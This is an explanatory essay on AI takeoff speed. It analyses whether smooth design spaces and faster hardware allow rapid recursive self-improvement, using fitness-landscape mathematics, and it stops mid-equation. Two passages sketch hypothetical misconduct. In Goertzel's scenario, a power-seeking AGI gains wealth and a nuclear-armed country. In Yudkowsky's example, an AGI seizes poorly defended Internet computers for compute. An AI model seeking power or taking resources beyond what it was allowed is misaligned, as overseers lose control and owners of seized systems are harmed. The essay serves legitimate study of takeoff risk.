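# When recursive self-improvement leads to a hard takeoff: smoothness of the space of AI designs and hardware speed

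## The argument and its background

Recursive self-improvement occurs when an artificial intelligence (AI) system improves its own design, or designs a successor, and the improved system then does the next round. This differs from ordinary engineering, in which AI systems get better but the engineers stay about as clever as they were. Writers on the subject disagree mostly about how fast the process would run. A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within minutes to months, and a soft takeoff is the same rise over years or decades.

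One argument for a hard takeoff rests on two conditions. First, similar designs near the first human-level system must have similar intelligence, so that the system can search for better versions of itself through small changes. Second, faster hardware must speed the system up without reducing its intelligence. A further claim is that the takeoff's speed depends on how fast the design improves compared with the hardware it runs on.

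### Good's argument

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) credits the basic argument to a 1965 article by the statistician I. J. Good. Suppose that people build a machine more intelligent than any person. Designing machines takes intelligence, so the machine does it better than its makers did. It can therefore design a better machine than any that people could design, including itself. The new machine can design a better one still, and so on. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

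The argument implies that each generation of AI will be more capable than the last, but not how large each improvement will be or how long it will take. Whether there is an explosion depends on both. If each generation gained only half as much as the one before, the total gain would never exceed twice the first, even over endless generations. Progress would also be too slow to count as an explosion if each generation took a century.

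Later definitions tend to fill these gaps by stipulation. Eden, Steinhart, Pearce and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, describe a runaway series of self-improvement cycles in which each more intelligent generation appears faster than the last. The definition in the LessWrong forum's entry *Intelligence explosion* requires that a machine's work on its own cognitive powers bring fast and consistent returns over an extended period. Both definitions are stronger than Good's, which requires only a succession of machines. Because both include speed, adopting either one settles by definition whether an explosion would be fast.

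In *The Intelligence Explosion*, Salamon and Bostrom (2011) give four reasons why a takeoff could be fast. First, a digital mind can think faster when it moves to faster hardware, whereas a brain runs at a fixed rate. Second, anyone who has built one AI can make more by copying it. Third, developers can edit an AI and test variants as quickly as they can with other software. Fourth, once an AI is better at designing AI than the team that built it, each improvement also improves the designer, which is Good's loop.

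Salamon and Bostrom also look at how much growth rates have changed in the past. They say that in early prehistory, human infrastructure took about a million years to grow enough to support another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC the same growth took two centuries, and the modern world economy adds that amount every ninety minutes. They rightly conclude only that, although technology now takes years or decades to improve, it may not keep a similar pace after digital minds are invented. The figures don't show whether the pace would rise, or by how much.

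### Time scales

Authors draw the line between hard and soft takeoffs in different places. LessWrong's *AI takeoff* defines a hard takeoff as one that takes minutes, days or months, and a soft takeoff as one that takes years or decades. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, calls a takeoff hard if it takes minutes, hours or days and soft if it takes "many months or years", and notes that there is no precise boundary. A six-week takeoff would be hard by LessWrong's definition but between hard and soft by Sarma's.

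Ben Goertzel, who has worked for decades on artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with the full breadth of human intellectual abilities), uses the narrowest definition. In *Semihard Takeoff* (2014), a hard takeoff lasts "5 minutes" or a similarly short time. It also starts lower, from a harmless system below human level. He thinks this is unlikely and expects a "semihard" takeoff, in which an AGI takes a few years to get from slightly below human level to massively above it, with people and institutions involved throughout. That is a soft takeoff on LessWrong's scale, though Goertzel points out that going from toddler to adult level in five years and to superhuman level in five more would be very sudden by the standards of human history.

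None of his reasons concerns the design of minds or the speed of chips. He argues that people watching a subhuman system would probably notice if it started ordering hardware or using the network and memory in strange ways. A human-level AGI that wanted power would find a sudden grab too risky. It would do better to make money on the financial markets, settle in a country it could buy (his example is Azerbaijan, with a nuclear arsenal), and pay people to help with its research. Companies and governments would push to use early AGI systems anyway, so the systems' intelligence would grow through human institutions.

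The point about monitoring is the weakest of these. A commenter under the post replied that developers run large AI systems for months without constant monitoring, and that the people able to shut a system down might not want to. Even if Goertzel is right on every point, he has shown only that a hard takeoff would probably not happen, not that a system free of monitoring and bargains could not manage one. He says that he and Richard Loosemore have argued that an intelligence explosion is probable, but that this does not make a hard takeoff probable. More recently, Futurism's *Matter of Time* reported from a summit in Panama that he expects AGI could evolve rapidly into superintelligence, an AI with all the combined knowledge of human civilization.

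The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "foom" for hard takeoff. The economist Robin Hanson argued against the idea in a long debate with him in 2008, which the two men and their colleagues later published as a book.

### Speed of what?

These time scales don't specify what is changing so fast. Sarma defines takeoff speed as the rate at which the AI systems' own level of intelligence changes, and treats the speed of change in the surrounding world as a separate matter. He blames the word "explosion" for confusing the two, because it brings to mind a nuclear chain reaction and a society in pieces. He draws the unusual conclusion that a hard takeoff would disrupt the world less than a soft one if the systems' designers have given them the right values and stable goals, because more intelligent systems act with more information and skill. This conclusion depends heavily on that condition,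 but the distinction holds without it.

Other writers combine the growth of AI capability with its effects on society, or measure only the effects. The textbook chapter *Takeoff*, from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, defines takeoff speed as how quickly AI systems become dramatically more powerful and cause major societal changes. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano measures takeoff by economic output. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The important question on this view is whether governments and everyone else get time to prepare.

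Either measure can show a takeoff when the other does not. If a system went from human-level to far superhuman over a weekend in a sealed laboratory, Sarma would have to call that a hard takeoff, but it would not show up in any economic statistic. If human-level systems never got any smarter but firms ran hundreds of millions of copies, world output might double very quickly with no takeoff in Sarma's sense. The argument from smooth designs and fast hardware is about how intelligent the systems are, so slow economic growth would not refute it and a boom would not confirm it.

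### Goertzel's hypothesis and the argument as premises

The book *Singularity Hypotheses* (Springer, 2012) collects essays on the technological singularity, each with a critical response. Its editors posted extended abstracts on a blog in 2011, including Goertzel's *The Hard Takeoff Hypothesis* (2011). The abstract begins with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil's concept of the singularity, an interval in which important technological change comes too fast for an individual human mind to follow even in outline. Goertzel writes that curves of progress in various areas suggest such a singularity around 2040 to 2060 if current trends continue.

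That claim is about technology as a whole, whereas a hard takeoff is one kind of system gaining intelligence very fast. Curves of overall progress could be used to date the arrival of human-level AI, but not to determine how long the system would then take to become more intelligent. Estimating that time requires an argument about the system itself. The six steps below reconstruct such an argument, but their wording and details are not Goertzel's.

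*Architecture* means an AI system's algorithms, structure and training method, but not the hardware it runs on. *Mindspace* is the set of all possible designs for minds, with some measure of how far apart two designs are. On most sensible measures, two neural networks that differ by a single layer are close together, while a neural network and a program of hand-written rules are far apart. One can picture mindspace as a map on which the height at each point represents the intelligence of that design. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Goertzel defines intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments.

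1. A human-level AGI exists, and it can do AI design.
2. It lies in a smooth region of mindspace, one where similar architectures have similar intelligence.
3. That region contains much more intelligent designs, and small steps lead from the AGI to them.
4. Faster hardware speeds the AGI up without impairing its intelligence.
5. Therefore rapid self-improvement is feasible.
6. How rapid it is depends on the ratio of architecture progress to hardware progress.

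The first premise requires more than the ability to edit code. Yudkowsky, in *Hard takeoff*, expects a discontinuity when an AI understands how to do AI theory as human researchers do it, not just rewrite its own source code. Loosemore and Goertzel, in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, say the one absolute prerequisite of an explosion is that the AGI be smart enough to understand its own design. They think this follows almost automatically from the AGI being general, because some humans would understand how it works and an AGI by definition has all the kinds of intelligence that humans have. They concede that people differ in skill, so the AGI that sets off the explosion would have to be an above-average designer.

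Even a capable designer may not change much. *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?* quotes J. Storrs Hall's objection that a human-level AI computer scientist simply adds one more scientist to a field that is already working on the problem. The paper replies that an adult researcher who can be cloned is worth more than a single person. This is a good reply, but its strength depends on how many copies the available hardware can run, since ten extra researchers would make little difference in a field of thousands.

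*Why AI may not foom* in effect grants the copies and still finds no hard takeoff. It considers an AGI whose effective intelligence equals that of all the world's AI researchers combined. Such an AGI would make progress at the rate they do, so it might need decades to double its own intelligence. This calculation holds only if the AGI also thinks at their speed. If it ran ten times faster and nothing else slowed it down, twenty years of work would take two. If it ran a thousand times faster, the figure Loosemore and Goertzel have in mind, the same work would take about a week. The step from "self-improvement" to "rapid" therefore depends heavily on the fourth premise.

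Salamon and Bostrom write as though a mind moved to faster hardware simply thinks faster, but Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in a chapter of the printed volume, explicitly avoid assuming this. LessWrong's *AI takeoff* describes one way the assumption could fail. It gives two reasons why a takeoff might be soft: the learning algorithm may demand too much of the hardware, or the AI may depend on real-world feedback that has to play out in real time. A faster chip does not help a system while it waits three months for the result of an experiment.

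### The premise that is easily left out

Short statements of the argument usually go straight from the conditions on designs and hardware to the conclusion, omitting premise 3. Smoothness means that small changes in design bring small changes in intelligence, but it does not mean that any of those changes are improvements. A level plain and the top of a gentle hill are both smooth, yet a system on either could search its surroundings forever without finding higher ground.

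The usual argument for premise 3 supports only half of it. Salamon and Bostrom observe that humans are the first species intelligent enough to produce a technological civilization, and that such a species is more likely to be merely the first to cross that threshold than to be near the upper limit of possible intelligence. This is a fair reason to believe that much more intelligent designs exist somewhere in mindspace, but it is not evidence about whether they lie in the same smooth region as the first AGI, with a path of small steps leading up to them.

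Nick Bostrom's treatment in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a place for the missing premise. He writes the rate of change in intelligence as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. *Superintelligence 6*, a post written for a reading group on the book, breaks the case for a fast takeoff into separate assumptions. One is that optimization power grows at an increasing rate after the "crossover", the point from which the system's own work drives most of its improvement. Another is that recalcitrance does not grow much between the crossover and superintelligence. This second assumption is closely related to premise 3. If each improvement is about as easy to find as the last, the rate of improvement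 rises with optimization power. If each is much harder to find than the one before, the system's progress may slow even as it becomes more intelligent.

The post's writer considers a different assumption the most controversial, namely that effort before the crossover is already high enough, relative to resistance, to bring explosive growth, or else that the crossover is close. Other critics have challenged something closer to premise 3. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the hypothesis that self-improving agents will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human rests on growth assumptions its defenders have not supported well enough. Someone could accept that mindspace around the first AGI is entirely smooth and still raise this kind of objection, by questioning the grounds for expecting a long, steady climb.

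### The ratio, and what "feasible" means

Premise 6 has to be stated in quantities that one can measure in principle. The usual proxy for architecture progress is software efficiency, which is how much capability a system gets from a fixed amount of computation. The ratio is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of hardware. As a hypothetical example, if software efficiency doubled every six months and hardware every two years, the ratio would be four.

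A claim related to the ratio claim appears in Anders Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), which summarises a talk he gave with Carl Shulman. They argued that an early singularity would be slower and more predictable than a late one. This fits a remark by Salamon and Bostrom, who cite the same work. If software is what holds AI back, hardware keeps improving while researchers look for the right design, and by the time they find it there may be enough computing power to run the result at far more than human speed. This surplus is commonly called a hardware overhang. Premise 6 may therefore be too simple, because the stock of hardware at the moment of discovery matters as well as the growth rates afterwards, and a ratio of growth rates leaves it out.

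Step 5 concludes only that rapid self-improvement is feasible. Whether it happens depends on things the premises don't cover: whether someone pays for the hardware, whether the operators let the process run, and whether the AGI or its owners try at all. Goertzel's 2014 doubts are about whether it will happen, so a person can share them and still accept every premise. *Why AI may not foom* instead disputes that self-improvement would be rapid. An AGI that needs decades to double its intelligence does improve itself, as the first three premises allow, but it does so slowly.

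The modest conclusion is easier to defend and less alarming. Salamon and Bostrom go well beyond it when they write that the range of scenarios in which takeoff is not fairly rapid "appears comparatively small, although non-negligible". This is a judgement about probability, and reaching it from the premises above would require knowing how likely each premise is and how often a feasible takeoff actually happens.

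## What it means for similar designs to have similar intelligence

The smoothness condition, which says that similar designs have similar intelligence, is too vague to check because almost any two systems are alike in some respect. To make it exact, we need a set of designs, a distance d(a, b) between any two designs a and b, and a score I(a) for how intelligent design a is.

### Lipschitz smoothness

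The standard way to make such a condition exact bears the name of the nineteenth-century mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz. A region is Lipschitz smooth with constant L if every pair of designs in it satisfies

|I(a) − I(b)| ≤ L · d(a, b)

The gap in intelligence between two designs is then at most L times the distance between them. Suppose intelligence is measured from 0 to 100 points, distance is the number of changes to the design, and L is 2. One change can then move intelligence by at most 2 points, and ten changes by at most 20.

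The limit rules out small changes that wreck the system, which is why the argument for a hard takeoff needs something like it, but it also rules out small changes that greatly improve the system. A gain of G points takes at least G/L changes. With L at 2, a system needs at least 25 changes to gain 50 points, and with L at 0.1 it needs at least 500. In a very smooth region, a system can therefore search safely but needs many changes to improve much, so it improves fast only if it makes those changes quickly.

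The inequality is informative only if L is small compared with the range of scores, because any finite set of designs satisfies it for some value of L. For example, if scores run from 0 to 100 and different designs are always at least one change apart, L = 100 works for every assignment of scores, including a random one.

Continuity is a much weaker property. It requires only that the change in intelligence can be made as small as one likes by making the change in design small enough, however small that has to be. If a design had a dial that turned from 0 to 1, its intelligence could rise from 0 to 100 points between 0.500 and 0.501 and still be continuous, although the Lipschitz constant would be at least 100,000. For computer programs, any assignment of scores counts as continuous, because no program lies between two that differ by a single character.

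Biologists usually measure something else, the statistical correlation between neighbours. They study fitness landscapes, which assign a reproductive value to each possible genotype. Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues (2017), in *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes*, give the usual definition, here with I in place of fitness:

ρ(d) = (average of I(a)·I(b) over pairs at distance d − square of the average of I) / variance of I

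A value of 1 means the two scores in a pair always match, and 0 means one score doesn't help predict the other.

A high correlation between neighbouring designs does not guarantee a small L, because correlation averages over pairs while the Lipschitz inequality must hold for every pair. Suppose that scores in a region have a standard deviation of 20 points and neighbours usually differ by about a point, but one change in a thousand lowers the score by 50 points. The correlation between neighbours stays above 0.99, yet L is at least 50. A small L does guarantee a high correlation where every design has equally many neighbours, because the average squared difference between paired scores then equals twice the variance times 1 − ρ(d), and the Lipschitz inequality caps it at L²d².

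The argument for a hard takeoff probably needs a condition between the two. A system that tests each variant before adopting it can discard the bad ones, so a rare disaster does it little harm. But an average over a whole region could look good because of designs far from the one that matters. A reasonable compromise is to require the inequality to hold for, say, 95 percent of the changes a designer would try on systems near the first human-level one.

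### Choosing a measure of intelligence

The most general candidate for I is universal intelligence, a measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, explains that it gives every agent a number between 0 and 1:

universal intelligence = sum over all environments of (weight of the environment × expected performance in it)

The measure gives more weight to simpler environments and is close to Goertzel's definition of intelligence. A theoretical agent called AIXI, which no computer could run, gets the top score.

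The measure suits the smoothness condition because it depends only on what an agent achieves, not on how it works. Its definition therefore leaves open whether similar designs get similar scores. But nobody can test an agent in every environment. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, adds that no universal test of intelligence exists, and that IQ tests and scores on particular tasks are heavily biased against non-human minds.

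Benchmark scores are a practical substitute for a direct measure of intelligence, but the scoring rule can create or hide a jump. Suppose a system passes a twenty-step task only if it gets every step right. If it succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time, it passes about 12 percent of the time. If a small improvement raises its reliability at each step to 99 percent, it passes about 82 percent of the time. A modest gain on single steps therefore appears as a leap on whole tasks. A benchmark that is too easy can hide a jump, because very different systems all score close to 100 percent.

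Hutter illustrates the same problem with chess programs scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect play. Replacing each score I with 1/(1 − I) keeps the programs in the same order but turns a step from 0.998 to 0.999 into a step from 500 to 1,000. If one change to the code produces that step, the space of designs looks smooth on the old scale but has a large jump on the new one. Hutter finds the old scale more plausible, because an extra 0.001 seems to make a program only slightly more intelligent. He also allows that a tiny advantage might decide which nearly perfect agents survive.

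The arithmetic doesn't determine which scale is right, but it does show that the premise and the conclusion have to use the same one. If someone measures smoothness on a compressed scale and then calls the resulting system "far superhuman" on a stretched one, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premise.

A poor choice of score can also make a route look blocked when it isn't. *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes* (Pahujani and Krug, 2025) describes a study of the fifteen mutations that separate the spike protein of the original Wuhan coronavirus from that of the Omicron BA.1 variant. The researchers scored the intermediate forms by how tightly they bind to human cells. Of the roughly 1.3 trillion orders in which the mutations could occur, none raised the score at every step. Omicron evolved anyway, and the researchers attributed its spread to its ability to evade the immune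 system, so binding strength was the wrong score.

Speed is best left out of I, because the hardware condition covers it separately. Yampolskiy imagines a series of minds that differ only in how long they pause after each computational step. Lengthening the pause from a nanosecond to a second is a trivial edit that makes the mind vastly slower but leaves its problem-solving ability comparable. If I measured answers per hour, this small edit would cause a huge drop in I.

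Speed and intelligence can't be completely separated, though. Hutter points out that many AI algorithms give better answers when they have more computation. A fair comparison therefore gives each design the same amount of computation per problem.

### Choosing a distance

A free choice of distance makes the condition empty. Define the distance between two designs as the gap between their scores, d(a, b) = |I(a) − I(b)|. The inequality then holds with L = 1 for every set of designs, even one whose scores come from a lottery. (Two designs with equal scores would be at distance zero, but adding a tiny constant to the distance between different designs repairs that.)

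Some of the maps of mindspace that Yampolskiy surveys come close to using this distance, because they place systems by ability. In Ivan Havel's "intelligence space", each axis measures an ability and each system is a point. J. Storrs Hall sorts minds by how they compare with people, from "hypohuman" to "hyperhuman". Neighbours in Havel's space have similar abilities by construction, so they have similar intelligence. That doesn't help a system trying to improve itself, because two neighbours could have no code in common.

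The smoothness condition is meaningful only if the distance between designs reflects the changes a designer can make. One way to define such a distance is to list the basic changes available, such as editing a line of code, replacing a component or altering a training setting, and let d(a, b) be the smallest number of them needed to turn a into b. Smoothness then limits how much a given amount of design work can change a system's intelligence.

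Which designs count as similar depends heavily on which changes count as a single move. Yampolskiy treats every mind as a program, which is a string of binary digits and therefore a whole number. The numbers 7 and 8 are next to each other, but in binary they are 0111 and 1000, which differ in every digit. Counting edited characters is more sensible, but it gives correcting a comment the same weight as changing a plus sign to a minus. Counting replaced components is closer to how engineers work, although one replacement may alter thousands of lines.

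More powerful moves also bring designs closer together, which makes the inequality harder to satisfy. A designer who can replace an entire memory system in one move can change the score a lot at once. By the definition, this designer works in a rougher space than someone who edits one character at a time, even though being able to make larger changes is not a disadvantage. Values of L can therefore be compared only when they are based on the same list of moves.

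Comparing designs also requires deciding which differences belong to the design. Yampolskiy classifies minds by their design, knowledge, embodiment, abilities and goals. He divides designs into those copied from existing minds (such as a scanned human brain), those that evolve, and those that engineers build for a purpose. A mind may start with no knowledge, broad knowledge, or expertise in a few fields. He counts two minds with the same design but different knowledge as different minds, like identical twins.

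For the smoothness condition, d should measure only differences in architecture, with knowledge, embodiment and goals held fixed, while the score I should measure abilities. Knowledge is hard to hold fixed in a system that learns, because the same architecture is useless before training and may be highly intelligent afterwards. I(a) therefore has to mean the intelligence of design a after some standard course of training. Two very similar designs can then produce very different trained systems, since a one-line change to the training method may alter every number in the resulting network.

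Yampolskiy also cites the philosopher Aaron Sloman, who argued in 1984 that the space of possible minds contains many discontinuities. Sloman divided minds by features such as whether they can make logical inferences, model others or be reprogrammed. Even if he was right, the argument for a hard takeoff could hold, because it requires only one smooth region, and minds that differ in kind can still have similar scores.

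In practice, designers have to build and test variants to find out whether a region is smooth, because they can't tell by reading the code. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation that Yampolskiy cites, shows that no general procedure can determine the non-trivial properties of arbitrary programs.

### NK landscapes

A simple model called the NK landscape shows how smoothness depends on the way the parts of a design interact. The biologist Stuart Kauffman and his collaborators devised it in the 1980s to study evolution, and according to Hwang and colleagues, researchers in management science and economics have since adopted it. Schmiegelt and Krug (2013) describe the model as follows in *Evolutionary accessibility of modular fitness landscapes*. A design is a row of N components, each in one of two states. The distance between two designs (the Hamming distance) is the number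 of components in which they differ. How much each component contributes to the total score depends on its own state and the states of K other components. The model draws a random contribution for each combination of those states.

If N = 20, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 designs, and each has 20 neighbours that differ from it in one component. Each contribution lies between 0 and 1, and I is the average of the twenty. A peak is a design that scores higher than all its neighbours.

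If K = 0, no component affects any other. Changing one component alters only its own contribution, so the average moves by at most 1/20, and the space is Lipschitz smooth with L = 0.05. Each component has a better state and a worse one, regardless of the states of the others. The only peak is the design with every component in its better state, and it can be reached from any other design in at most twenty changes, each an improvement.

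If K = 19, every component affects every other, so a single change redraws all twenty contributions. A design's score then gives no information about its neighbours' scores. Biologists call this a "house of cards" landscape, because one change brings down the whole structure. The model guarantees only L = 1, the full width of the scale, which places no limit on how much one change can alter the score.

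The expected number of peaks follows from a short calculation. A design and its 20 neighbours have 21 independent scores, and each of the 21 is equally likely to be the highest. The chance that a given design is a peak is therefore 1/21, and the expected number of peaks is

2^20 / 21 ≈ 49,932

Pahujani and Krug use the general form of this result to resolve an old dispute. Sewall Wright, who introduced fitness landscapes in 1932, thought that evolving populations would have trouble reaching the highest peak because they would get stuck on the many lower ones. Ronald Fisher replied that a peak in a space of many dimensions has to be fitter than a great many neighbours, so few designs would be peaks. Both were right, because the share of designs that are peaks, 1/(N + 1), shrinks as N grows, while the number of peaks rises rapidly. With a thousand components, only about one design in a thousand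 is a peak, but there are still roughly 10^298 peaks.

Real designs presumably fall between K = 0 and K = N − 1. Hwang and colleagues note that fitness landscapes measured in experiments on real organisms are less rugged than the house-of-cards model predicts. This mildly supports the smoothness condition, but the evidence is about genes, and evolution had already selected the organisms studied.

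Counting peaks is also different from measuring L. Rescaling the scores in the landscape with full interaction to lie between 0.500 and 0.501 makes it Lipschitz smooth with L = 0.001, but one in twenty designs is still a peak, because peaks depend only on the order of the scores.

### Modular designs

Suppose the components are divided into modules, and each component interacts with all the others in its module but with none outside it. A design is a peak exactly when every module is at a peak, so the expected number of peaks for the whole design is the product of the expected numbers for the modules. With b modules of m components each, Schmiegelt and Krug give this number as 2^N/(m + 1)^b, a result they credit to Alan Perelson and Catherine Macken. The table shows the results for the twenty-component example.

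| Components per module | Number of modules | Largest possible effect of one change (L) | Expected peaks | Tests needed to try every state of each module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.05 | 1 | 40 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.10 | 18 | 40 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.20 | 336 | 80 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.50 | 8,666 | 2,048 |
| 20 | 1 | 1.00 | 49,932 | 1,048,576 |

Smaller modules make the space smoother, because a change in one module doesn't affect what the others contribute. They also make the space far easier to search. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) applies this idea to self-improving AI under the name near-decomposability, a term from Herbert Simon. In a nearly decomposable system, components interact strongly within a module and only weakly across modules. An AI with this structure could split the problem of improving itself into smaller ones, each with a search space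 orders of magnitude smaller. In the table, five modules of four components reduce the search from about a million tests to eighty.

But the smoothness comes from having fewer interactions, and grouping them into modules adds nothing to it. Hwang and colleagues point out that the correlation between neighbouring designs depends only on the number of components (N) and the number of others each one interacts with (K), so it is the same whether or not the interactions are grouped into modules. Modules may even produce more peaks. *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* (2023) records a conjecture that no pattern with the same number of interactions has a higher expected number of peaks than the formula for modules gives.

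*Simple sign epistasis and evolutionary detours in fitness landscapes* (2026) reports that the choice of which components interact can dramatically alter how often a change that helps in one design does harm in another. Researchers had long thought that the pattern of interactions hardly mattered, and Kauffman's own simulations seemed to confirm this.

Modules can also block a search that makes one change at a time. Schmiegelt and Krug start from the exact opposite of the best design, with every component in the other state, and ask whether any direct route to the best design improves the design at every step. In a module of two components, there is a one-in-three chance that no such route exists, because either change alone would make the design worse. One blocked module blocks the entire route, so with ten modules the chance of an open route is (2/3)^10, or about 1.7 percent. In simulations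 with sixteen components, landscapes with tangled patterns of interaction had an open route more than half the time for some values of K, while modular landscapes almost never had one.

This objection to modularity applies only to a searcher that doesn't know where the modules are. A designer who knows their boundaries can try all four states of each two-component module, keep the best, and find the best overall design in forty tests. Evolution by single mutations can't do this. An AI that understands its own design presumably could, which is another reason the argument's first premise requires more than the ability to edit code.

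All this assumes that a human-level mind can be modular. Takahashi, whose article first appeared in Japanese in 2018, noted that nobody had tested whether engineers could build agents with human-level abilities as nearly decomposable systems, or whether the wiring of the human brain is nearly decomposable. Well-organized source code doesn't show that a system is modular, because training may spread a single ability across many parts of a network. Even a modular system has connections between its modules, and Takahashi treats their arrangement as a separate design problem. Changing the format in which modules exchange information could affect all of them at once, so intelligence might vary smoothly with changes inside modules but abruptly with changes to the connections between them.

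### Hard cases

The inequality holds both on a level plain and on a smooth hilltop, though neither has a more intelligent design nearby. On a plain, all designs are equally intelligent, so L is zero. Plains can be very large. To prove that there are infinitely many minds, Yampolskiy imagines a mind whose favourite number is N, then a copy whose favourite number is N + 1, and so on without end. Presumably, all these minds are equally intelligent.

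Suppose that the AGI is on the hilltop with a score of 60, and that every change to its design would lower that score by one point. L is then 1, and the AGI can accurately predict that each change would lower its score.

Ordinary software has the opposite problem. If distance is the number of characters edited, hardly any region of working programs is smooth, because almost every working program has a neighbour that doesn't run. For example, deleting one bracket can stop a program from running and take its score from 60 to zero, so L is at least 60 in any region that contains both versions.

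A defender of the condition could restrict the set of designs to programs that run. This helps with missing brackets, but a reversed sign can make a program useless even if it still runs. If the defender then excludes every design that scores much worse than its neighbours, the condition becomes true by construction, as it did when distance was defined as the gap in scores. It is more honest to keep the broken programs and require the inequality to hold for most changes rather than all, or to count only changes that keep the program valid, such as exchanging one working component for another.

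A smooth region may be tiny. A region that contains a single design always satisfies the inequality. In the twenty-component model, 1,351 designs, about 0.13 percent of the total, lie within three changes of any starting design. If L is 0.05, none of them can score more than 0.15 above the starting design.

If each change to a design within a smooth region moves its intelligence score by at most L points, the region must extend at least G/L changes from the AGI to include an improvement of G points. For example, if L is half a point and superintelligence is fifty points above the first AGI, the region must extend at least a hundred changes. Showing that the AGI still works after five or ten changes would cover at most a tenth of that distance.

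## Whether smoothness is enough for self-improvement

Even if the first human-level AGI lies in a wide smooth region that contains better designs, it still has to find them. The simplest method is for the system to propose a design close to its own, predict or test how intelligent that design is, adopt it if it scores higher, and repeat. The time each round takes is the *generation time*.

### How smoothness helps the search

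Smoothness helps because testing one design gives information about its neighbours' scores. If the Lipschitz condition holds with L = 2 points per change and a system scores 60, every design within three changes of it scores between 54 and 66. The system can also use bad results to skip designs. If a variant scores 40, nothing within ten changes of it can beat 60. In the twenty-component model with L = 0.05, if a variant scores 0.15 below the current best, none of the 1,351 designs within three changes of it can beat the current best.

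Correlation between neighbours gives weaker help, but it is probably closer to what a real designer would have. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the correlation between neighbours is 0.9. The neighbours of a design that scores 70 then average 68, and about a third of them beat it. With no correlation they would average 50, and only one in 44 would beat it. The difference grows as the system improves. At a score of 90, about 18 percent of neighbours are still better in the smooth region, against roughly one in 31,600 in the rough one. A system picking changes at random would need about six tests per improvement in the first case and tens of thousands in the second. (Most changes to a good design make it worse in both.)

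If the smoothness condition is true, it addresses one of the obstacles that Yampolskiy (2015) lists in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. He cites the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which, roughly, no search method beats any other on average over every possible assignment of scores. He concludes that a search through all mind designs is hopeless because we have no information to narrow it. The smoothness condition would provide such information.

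A loop that accepts only improvements can still get stuck on a low peak. Yampolskiy notes that if the landscape has such peaks, a system may be unable to guarantee that it never becomes less intelligent, even temporarily. Software has an advantage over evolution because the old version can keep running while the system explores a worse design that might lead to a better one. The system can also try two changes at once. Twenty components have 190 possible pairs, which is manageable, but a thousand components have 499,500.

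### The cost of small steps

Because gains in a smooth region are small, a hard takeoff has to fit many steps into a short time. If each step raises capability by 5 percent, a hundred steps multiply it by

1.05^100 ≈ 131

With a generation time of a week, that takes nearly two years, which is too slow for a hard takeoff. If the whole loop ran 100 times as fast, it would take a week. The table gives the figures for steps of other sizes.

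| Gain per step | Steps needed to multiply capability by about 131 | Time at one step a week | Time at 100 times that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 490 | 9.4 years | 5 weeks |
| 5% | 100 | 1.9 years | 1 week |
| 10% | 51 | 1 year | 3.6 days |
| 50% | 12 | 12 weeks | 20 hours |
| 100% | 7 | 7 weeks | 12 hours |

If each step is a 50 percent improvement, the takeoff is hard even without any speed-up, but if each step is 1 percent, it is hard only if the loop runs much faster than once a week. Whether the whole loop can speed up, including the training and the tests, depends on hardware.

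The example also depends on compounding. If each step added 5 percent of the *original* capability, a hundred steps would multiply it by only six. Smoothness alone fits these equal gains better, because if each step is one change, a fixed L caps every gain at the same number of points, however intelligent the system has become. With compounding, the hundredth step adds about 125 times as many points as the first, so L must be large enough to allow the hundredth. The compounding steps are equal when measured by the logarithm of capability, but then the smoothness premise also has to hold for the logarithm.

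Small gains are also hard to detect. Suppose a system passes 60 percent of the tasks on a benchmark, and a 5 percent improvement takes it to 63. To distinguish this from luck by the usual margin of two standard errors, each version has to attempt about 2,100 tasks. For a 1 percent improvement, each needs about 53,000. A designer can reduce these numbers by giving both versions the same tasks, but a gain one-fifth the size still needs about twenty-five times as much testing. In very smooth regions, improvement therefore takes more steps, and each step takes longer to check.

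### Yudkowsky's jumps

A system might instead improve through a few insights that each improve it a great deal. Yudkowsky defended this view in his 2008 debate with Hanson. He argued that evolution can search only near existing genomes, whereas a designer who understands why a system works can use that understanding to search more cleverly. He also suggested that the space of designs might have a natural threshold where a few final adjustments turn a tolerable mind into an excellent one, and he offered the difference between humans and chimpanzees as slight evidence for this.

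If he is right about the threshold, the smoothness condition fails there, because designs a few adjustments apart differ greatly in intelligence. A hard takeoff could still happen, and in fewer steps, but the system would find it harder to tell in advance which adjustments mattered.

Another of Yudkowsky's jumps comes from more hardware. In his example, an AGI runs on a thousand processors and improves so slowly that its planned changes will take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the Internet, or rents a great many. If 10,000 times the computing power makes it only ten times faster at improving itself, the fifty years become five, and each later improvement also runs on the larger stock of machines. Because the AGI's design hasn't changed, a jump like this could occur even in a perfectly smooth region of mindspace.

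Yudkowsky had a more general argument for expecting extremes. A constant research effort might produce steady growth, y = mt, where y is capability, t is time and m is a constant. If capability itself does the research, the equation becomes

dy/dt = m·y, so y = e^(mt), starting from 1

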